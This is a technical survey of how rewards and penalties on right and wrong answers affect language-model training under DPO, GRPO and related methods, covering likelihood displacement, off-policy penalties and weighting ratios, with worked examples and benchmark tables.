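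Two solutions that differ in one early token can easily meet the condition for both to fall. Suppose the same word comes next in both, with probability 0.9 after the right token and 0.5 after the wrong one. The reward raises the word's logit by 0.1 and the penalty lowers it by 0.5. If the network treats the two contexts as the same, the word's logit falls by 0.4 in both, and the correct solution becomes less probable. If the word has only one alternative, ‖g_w‖² is 0.02 and g_w·g_l is 0.10, so the reward would need more than five times the penalty's weight to prevent the fall. Smaug, a variant of DPO that Ren discusses, can multiply the reward's weight by up to 50.

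### From No to Yes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases in which training reduces the preference loss but the preferred answers become less probable. They showed that this can happen even with one-word answers and a single training prompt. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

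| Model | Preferred word | Dispreferred word | Probability of the preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

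When the preferred word was Yes and the dispreferred one was No, the probability went mainly to other spellings of Yes, which did no harm. Probability moved to words with a different meaning when the preferred and dispreferred words were similar.

This can happen in a model that computes a single number h from the prompt, where each word's logit is h times that word's weight, plus a constant. Suppose the weights are −2 for Never, −1 for No and +1 for Yes. Raising No relative to Never then requires a larger h, which also raises Yes.

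| Increase in h | Never | No (preferred) | Yes | Odds of No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 85.0% | 10.0% | 17 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 52.9% | 46.0% | 46 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 13.5% | 86.4% | 126 |

Training raises the odds of No against Never at every step, but the model changes its answer to Yes. Real networks compute thousands of such numbers, and training also changes each word's weights. This second change has the same effect as a plain softmax update and raises the probability of No, so displacement occurs only when the shared part of the update is large enough to overcome that increase.

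For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score that estimates the danger before training. At each position of an answer, the network computes a hidden vector, a list of numbers from which it calculates the logits. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer and H_l the sum over the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²

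The CHES score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores. The preferred answers' probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in those with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. CHES also tends to be high when the dispreferred answer is longer, because nearly all the hidden vectors point in broadly similar directions.

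### A safety experiment that reduced refusals

Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following, and Tajwar and colleagues found that it outperformed fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm even though the preferred answers became less probable. Displacement matters more when the answers that become more probable are dangerous.

To test such a case, Razin and colleagues tried to train two models to refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model ranked them. DPO training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training requests, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

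The problem occurred even though the models themselves had generated the pairs at the start of training. Similarity between the two answers in a pair seems to have caused it. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs in which both answers complied.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answers also kept refusal rates from falling, but it raised them less than filtering did. The added term supports the preferred answer but leaves the penalty on a nearly identical refusal in place, while filtering removes that penalty but discards most of the data.

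### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

GRPO penalises answers that the current model wrote, so it mostly avoids penalising answers that are improbable from the start. But right and wrong solutions to the same problem still share many steps. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Wenlong Deng and colleagues measured how the penalties affect right answers, one question at a time. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers. They made one GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-probability of the right answers, and reset the model before the next question. For comparison, they repeated the update with the penalties set to zero.

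For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right answers to a significant share of AIME problems became less probable. For two small Qwen models, many right answers to MATH problems gained very little probability. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Removing the penalties on wrong answers made the gains substantially larger, and several times larger on many of the worst-affected questions. But on some questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's right answers gained more with the penalties than without them.

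Positive-only training raised the likelihood of the sampled right answers more than GRPO did, but the resulting model was less accurate. After full training on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics tests with positive-only training and 41.1% with GRPO. The likelihood measurement covers only particular answers, whereas accuracy depends on the total probability of all right answers. A penalty can limit the rise in one correct solution's probability while other correct solutions become more likely.

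The right answers gained least where a wrong answer was partly correct. Some of these wrong answers had the right result in the wrong format. One problem was to count the odd prime numbers below 30. The wrong solution listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The penalties that most harmed the correct solution included those on the tokens "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which all belonged to valid steps.

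The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong answer against all the tokens in the group's right answers. Each comparison multiplies two similarities, one between the tokens' hidden vectors and one between the logit changes that rewarding each token would cause. A high total means penalising the token would make the right answers less probable, so training reduces the penalty on tokens above a threshold. In the one-update test, removing these penalties consistently increased the right answers' gains in probability, while removing penalties from the same number of random tokens helped only a little.

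The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the five tests after full training.

| Model | Training problems | Before | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

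NTHR raised the average score every time, but much of the gain came from the smallest benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5% on the AMC problems but fell by 1.0 point on MATH500 and 3.1 points on OlympiadBench. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on MATH, solving one more AIME problem accounts for most of the improvement. The evidence from the one-update tests that NTHR finds the harmful tokens is stronger than the evidence from the final scores that it makes models more accurate. NTHR needs at least one right answer in the group, so it can't help when every answer is wrong.

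### Why old wrong answers are worse

On-policy training stops penalising a wrong answer once the model no longer writes it. Training on a fixed dataset keeps penalising the answer on every pass, even when the model would almost never write it, which is when squeezing is strongest.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* demonstrated the danger by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems and was then trained only on this fixed set of solutions. Right answers had a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, with no baseline or KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, but by the end of one pass over the data, most of its outputs were degenerate and did not state a final answer in the required form.

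PPO made little progress, because most samples soon moved outside its clipping limits and stopped contributing. DPO did better but remained well below the paper's own method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR). Training on the right answers alone was stable but left the model substantially less accurate than TOPR did. The wrong answers were therefore useful once the damage from penalising them was limited.

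TOPR rewards right answers at full strength and multiplies the penalty on a wrong answer y by

min(π(y)/μ(y), 1)

where μ(y) is the probability of y under the model that wrote it. When a wrong answer falls to 1% of its original probability, its penalty also falls to 1%. The paper proves that this gives the training objective an upper limit, so training can no longer improve it endlessly by suppressing wrong answers. If the factor had any minimum above zero, the limit would disappear.

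Suppose an improbable wrong answer receives many small penalties, and let t be the step size times the number of penalties. If we ignore all other updates, the answer's probability falls to e^(−t) of its original value without the taper, and to 1/(1 + t) of it with the taper. At t = 100, these fractions are less than 10⁻⁴³ and about 1%, so without the taper, nearly all of the training goes into suppressing an answer the model was already very unlikely to write.

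Keeping the rewards at full strength also protects right answers. When the data contain few right answers, the penalties lower the probability of most stored solutions, including the right ones. In the experiments, TOPR recovered from this drop, but a version that applied the taper to right and wrong answers alike did not.

The upper limit of 1 on the factor matters less in ordinary conditions. In the standard set-up, the method was just as accurate without it, although its gradients grew steadily larger. With 60% negative data and a much looser cap on gradient size than usual, TOPR still improved on the original model, but the version without the limit ended with 31% bad solutions, up from 12% before training.

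Lowering the baseline is a simpler way to reduce the pressure on wrong answers. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe how lowering it puts more emphasis on high-reward samples, while raising it penalises low-reward ones more. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that, in general, only a baseline as low as the lowest reward guarantees stability. With rewards of +1 and −1, that baseline is −1, which gives wrong answers zero weight and makes the method positive-only training.

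The taper can also weaken a penalty as early as the first training step. If another model wrote a wrong answer and gave it a probability 1,000 times higher than the trained model does, the factor starts at 0.001. DPO would give the same answer its full initial weight of β/2. However, applying the taper requires the probability the other model assigned to the answer, which datasets collected from people or closed models usually don't include.

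## How much weight each side should get

Tapering the penalties on old answers gives wrong answers less weight than right ones, while some other methods give wrong answers more weight. The recommendations are hard to compare because researchers state them in two units.

Let w₊ be the weight of the reward on each right answer, w₋ the weight of the penalty on each wrong one, and p the success rate. The per-answer ratio is w₊/w₋. The total ratio, p·w₊ / ((1 − p)·w₋), compares the total weight of the right answers in a large batch with that of the wrong ones. GRPO always has a total ratio of 1, so its per-answer ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is 3 at a success rate of 25% and 1/3 at 75%.

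With on-policy samples, the average update on a prompt is

(w₊ + w₋) × gradient of p

Shifting weight between positive and negative samples therefore doesn't change the direction of the average update. The ratio still matters because of noise, the optimiser, clipping and stale samples.

### More weight on wrong answers

In Weighted-REINFORCE, Zhu and colleagues kept the full penalty on wrong answers and multiplied the reward for right ones by 0.1. *AGPO* (2026) describes this as a reward of +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

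| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 | AMC23 Pass@1 | AMC23 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The gap between 56.7% and 50.0% on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30. The MATH results are more reliable. On MATH, the small reward raises Pass@1 by about a point over negative-only training and keeps nearly all of that method's Pass@256.

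Tang and colleagues tested Weighted-REINFORCE on three models and five benchmarks, two of them outside mathematics. Its average single-attempt score was 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO's, depending on the model.

One experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B multiplied the advantages of either the right or the wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and left the other side unchanged. More weight on right answers raised the training reward faster, but entropy fell and answers became shorter. More weight on wrong answers had the opposite effects. Doubling the weight on right answers gave much the same training curves as halving the weight on wrong ones, so the ratio mattered more than the absolute size of the weights. This is expected with Adam, which largely cancels any factor that multiplies the whole gradient.

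A positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 gave the best validation results. The experiments covered only five ratios, from 0.2 to 5, on one model, so the best value could be quite different from 0.5.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, ran a similar experiment on larger models and programming problems. They started from Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and divided every negative advantage by a constant δ, so the total ratio equals δ on every prompt. Entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1. They settled on 0.3 to 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter one. They explain that a small model's successes follow a few brittle patterns, so rewarding them speeds up the collapse.

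The effect on accuracy was mixed. With δ = 0.5, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than Dr. GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a test of competitive programming (35.7% against 37.4%), but higher on AIME 2024 (43.1% against 37.9%). Across the runs, higher entropy tended to go with less varied output.

Decugis and colleagues trace part of the rise in entropy to Adam. Rewards push unsampled tokens down and penalties push them up, and these small pushes cancel when the advantages sum to zero. When penalties outweigh rewards, a slight upward push remains. Adam enlarges it even for very improbable tokens, so thousands of unsuitable tokens become more likely together. This may have contributed to the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw in one of their negative-only runs.

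### Changing the weight of individual tokens

Tang and colleagues also changed the weights of selected tokens. Entropy rose when they gave extra weight to improbable tokens in right answers or to probable tokens in wrong answers. Extra weight on probable tokens in right answers or improbable tokens in wrong answers lowered it. The softmax rule predicts this pattern.

Their method, A3PO, builds on DAPO and strengthens the two kinds of update that raise entropy. It selects the least probable 20% of tokens in right answers and the most probable 20% in wrong ones, and multiplies their advantages by

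max(2 − 0.005s, 1)

where s is the training step. The factor starts at 2 and reaches 1 after 200 of the 300 steps. Tang and colleagues let it decay to limit the mismatch between the training and answer-generating programs, which heavier penalties widen. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
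| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

These scores are probably somewhat too high for every method, because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same five benchmarks.

Tang and colleagues then tested A3PO on Qwen3-8B-Base with parts removed, averaging the scores on three mathematics tests. The full method scored 53.2%. Removing the extra weight from either kind of token lowered the score to 50.8%, and removing it from both lowered it to 48.3%. Keeping the weighting factor at 2 throughout gave 51.8%. The benefit from the probable tokens in wrong answers is surprising, because the most probable fifth of the tokens in a solution usually have probabilities close to 1. The factor 1 − π makes the penalty on such tokens tiny, so doubling it should change little.

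### Deriving the weights from an objective

The choice of objective can also determine the ratio. Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), Chen and colleagues' method described earlier, treats the model in training as the distribution of right answers. That distribution and the sampling model together imply a distribution of wrong answers. NFT fits both the right-answer and wrong-answer distributions by maximum likelihood, so each wrong answer becomes a supervised example for the implied distribution.

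Let R be the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the copy that wrote it. The loss on a wrong answer is

−log[(1 − pR) / (1 − p)]

Differentiating gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of −pR/(1 − pR). When training is strictly on-policy, R is 1 and the penalty for each wrong answer is p/(1 − p), so the total weight on right answers equals the total penalty on wrong ones, as in GRPO. Multiplying both weights by √((1 − p)/p) then gives GRPO's weights exactly.

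NFT and GRPO penalise wrong answers differently once R moves away from 1. At p = 0.5, NFT's penalty falls from 1 to 0.33 if the wrong answer's probability has halved, and rises to 3 if it has grown by half. GRPO's probability ratio would change the penalty only to 0.5 and 1.5 in the same two cases, before any clipping.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) set the weights explicitly in PMPO, a preference method that can use preferred and dispreferred answers without pairing them. It maximises

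α × (mean log π of preferred answers) − (1 − α) × (mean log π of dispreferred answers) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Training is positive-only when α = 1 and negative-only when α = 0. The KL term is an average over the reference model's answers, so it becomes large if the model stops giving answers that the reference model often gives. With a large enough β, even negative-only training therefore has a stopping point, which penalties otherwise lack.

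How well this works depends on the reference model's success rate, p. Suppose the dispreferred answers are the reference model's own wrong answers, the preferred ones are its right answers, and each answer has an independent logit. If β is at least 1/(1 − p), negative-only training has a stable maximum at a success rate of βp/(β − 1). Equal weights (α = 0.5) halve the minimum β and give a success rate of p + 1/(2β). The table shows some final success rates.

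| Success rate of the reference model | β | Negative-only | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 2 | 2% | 26% |
| 1% | 1.02 | 51% | 50% |

Negative-only training works well at moderate values of β when the model is right half the time. If the model is right only once in a hundred attempts, β must be below about 1.02 to bring the success rate above a half, but training is unstable below 1.0101. Giving positive and negative samples equal weight works over a much wider range of β, because training on the preferred answers moves probability towards them.

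### Why stale answers need a different balance

Arnal and colleagues studied training on answers from another model, usually an older copy, without correcting for this. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE, weights each answer by r − V, where r is its reward and V is a baseline the experimenter chooses. With rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, V = 0 gives positive-only training and V = 1 gives negative-only training.

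Unlike an on-policy baseline, V determines where training ends when the sampling model μ is fixed. Let p_μ be the success rate of μ. For independent logits and V below p_μ, Arnal and colleagues prove that training converges to

π(y) = max(μ(y)[r(y) − V] − τ, 0) / (p_μ − V)

where τ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take the earlier example of two right answers, a and b, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer with 0.5.

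| Baseline V | Final probability of a | Final probability of b | Final probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline V makes the final model less varied, and b disappears well before V reaches the success rate of 0.5. This is the opposite of the usual on-policy result, in which more weight on penalties keeps more variety.

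Once V reaches p_μ, the model usually ends with a single answer. Above that point, which answer remains depends on where training started, and it may be wrong. For example, the earlier prompt had a right answer at 0.01 and wrong ones at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.04. If negative-only training uses a fixed sample of the starting model's answers and follows the average update in very small steps, the wrong answer that started at 0.40 ends with nearly all the probability.

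Weighted-REINFORCE gives samples the same weights, up to a constant factor, as REINFORCE with a baseline of 1/1.1, or about 0.91. This baseline is higher than the success rate on all but the easiest prompts. It is reasonable for nearly on-policy training but would be dangerous with old data.

In practice, training refreshes the sampling model before the trained model reaches the final distribution. With more steps between refreshes, the trained model gets closer to that distribution and may permanently eliminate more good answers. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend a lower baseline for staler data, although a very low one slows learning. Their intuition is that a model has less to learn from another model's failures because it might never have made those mistakes itself.

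Setting the baseline δ below the group's average reward adds δ to the weight of every sampled answer. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* points out that this is ordinary REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the older model, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) credits that term with keeping the model close to the data. But the term also imitates the older model's wrong answers. If the success rate on a prompt is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, each wrong answer gets a weight of +0.05, so training reinforces it.

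In an outside comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks under off-policy training, while GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored nine points higher on MATH500 but lower on the hardest tests, AMC23 and the two AIME tests.

### A hidden difference in scale

Equal total weights can still leave the two sides unbalanced if the answers are stale, meaning that an older copy of the model wrote them. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines training that doesn't use the older copy's probabilities. The loss in this training is the average of A × S, where A is an answer's group-relative advantage and S is its average negative log-probability per token under the current model. The advantages sum to zero, but the loss is not zero if wrong answers have since become much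 less probable than right ones.

Suppose a group has two right answers with A = 0.5 and S = 0.2, and two wrong ones with A = −0.5 and S = 0.8. Each right answer contributes 0.1 to the sum and each wrong one −0.4. ASymPO divides each answer's loss by its own S, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. Each right answer then contributes 0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The effective weights are 2.5 for each right answer and −0.625 for each wrong one.

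This diagnosis is incomplete because the size of a loss doesn't determine the size of its gradient. In the uncorrected loss, the gradient of an answer's average log-probability is multiplied by A, whatever the value of S. The harm comes from suppressing improbable answers without limit, as described earlier. Dividing by S helps because it weakens the penalty as a wrong answer becomes less probable. If the typical token probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the weight falls to about a quarter of its previous value. The taper in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* would cut the penalty on a long answer almost to zero after the same fall, but it requires the older model's probabilities.

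Liu and colleagues compared ASymPO with a simpler method, Scaled Policy Optimization (SPO), which multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2. They trained three models on 4,000 MATH problems with an asynchronous system. Training with the uncorrected loss collapsed on all three. The table gives average single-attempt accuracy, in percent, over six mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO with ratios and clipping | SPO | ASymPO |
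|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37.5 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.8 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.1 |

Both corrections prevented the collapse, but neither was consistently more accurate than GRPO. Their practical advantage is that the program generating the answers doesn't have to record probabilities. ASymPO gives more weight to right answers that are already probable, which could reduce variety. Eight attempts per problem are too few to measure this effect well.

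### Which steps deserve the blame

All the ratios so far apply to whole answers or to tokens chosen by their probability, so they can't separate a bad step from the correct steps around it.

To address this problem in mathematical reasoning, Setlur and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of a step by having the model complete the solution many times from that point and measuring how often it was right. A step's advantage is how much it changes this success rate. They found that training on negatives chosen step by step helped about as much as using eight times more synthetic data with positive samples only.

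Weighting each step by its advantage can help even when right answers are rare. A wrong solution starts with a success rate of p and ends at 0, so its step advantages sum to −p, while those of a right solution sum to 1 − p. These sums are the weights that the average-reward baseline gives to whole answers, so at p = 0.01 a whole wrong answer has a weight of only −0.01. But if its first steps find a good approach that raises the success rate to 0.50, and a later slip reduces it to 0, the good steps get a total of +0.49 and the slip gets −0.50.

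A model can therefore learn a lot from a single wrong answer to a hard problem if that answer comes close to succeeding. Most of what it learns is still which steps to reward, and finding those steps requires some right completions. If the model fails from every intermediate point, all the step advantages are zero. Generating the extra completions also takes a lot of compute.

### Ratios that depend on the success rate

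The next table converts the recommendations to total ratios. The row for Asymmetric REINFORCE uses an illustrative baseline 0.05 below the average reward.

| Method | Answers | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, or NFT with on-policy samples | Nearly on-policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | Nearly on-policy | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Best ratio of Tang and colleagues, applied to group-relative advantages | Nearly on-policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
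| Asymmetric REINFORCE | Stale | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| SPO | Stale | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For answers from a recent copy of the model, the recommended ratios are closer than the original figures suggest. Zhu and colleagues chose a per-answer ratio of 0.1, which is a total ratio of about 0.17 to 0.32 because their model solved between 63% and 76% of MATH problems. Tang and colleagues chose 0.5, and Decugis and colleagues chose 0.3 to 0.5 for their smaller model. All three favour penalties, which slow the loss of entropy, but keep some reward for right answers. For stale answers, the recommended ratios are above 1 because uncontrolled penalties are then the greater danger.

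Weighted-REINFORCE differs most from the other methods on hard prompts. At a success rate of 10%, its penalties carry 90 times as much total weight as its rewards. Its results come from a model that was usually right, so they don't support using the same weighting where right answers are rare.

Some methods do vary the total ratio with the success rate. Decugis and colleagues describe two from other groups. MC-GRPO subtracts the group's median reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, it therefore uses only right answers when at most half are right, and only wrong answers otherwise. HA-DW shifts the ratio gradually around a running average. If that average is 0.3, the total ratio is about 1.5 on a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.37 on one with an 80% success rate.

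Decugis and colleagues also tested such a rule. Their symmetric method gives a right answer a weight of (1 − p)² and a wrong one −p(1 − p), for a total ratio of 1. Their asymmetric method changes only the weight of wrong answers, to −p², for a total ratio of (1 − p)/p. This shifts penalties from hard prompts to easy ones and leaves the relative weights of the rewards unchanged. They trained both models on programming problems, and the table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent.

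| Method | 7B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 32B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 | 46.1 |
| Symmetric | 40.3 | 26.6 | 61.2 | 27.4 |
| Asymmetric | 40.0 | 27.4 | 62.8 | 58.7 |

Moving the penalties made almost no difference on the smaller model. On the larger one, the asymmetric method did slightly better at programming and far better on AIME. But much of the AIME gap comes from the symmetric method's unexplained drop to 27.4%, well below Dr. GRPO, so variation between training runs could explain a good part of it.

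The final method, FADE, uses the average success rate to decide which prompts get the most weight, and entropy to set the balance between right and wrong answers. It increases the penalties only when entropy falls below a target. FADE scored 40.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 with the smaller model and 63.1% with the larger one, the best result in each comparison. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also adjusts the weight of whole prompts by success rate, but it doesn't adjust the balance between right and wrong answers.

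These experiments compare weighting rules chosen in advance. None of them measures the best ratio separately for prompts with success rates of, say, 1%, 10% and 50%, using the same model and answers sampled equally recently.
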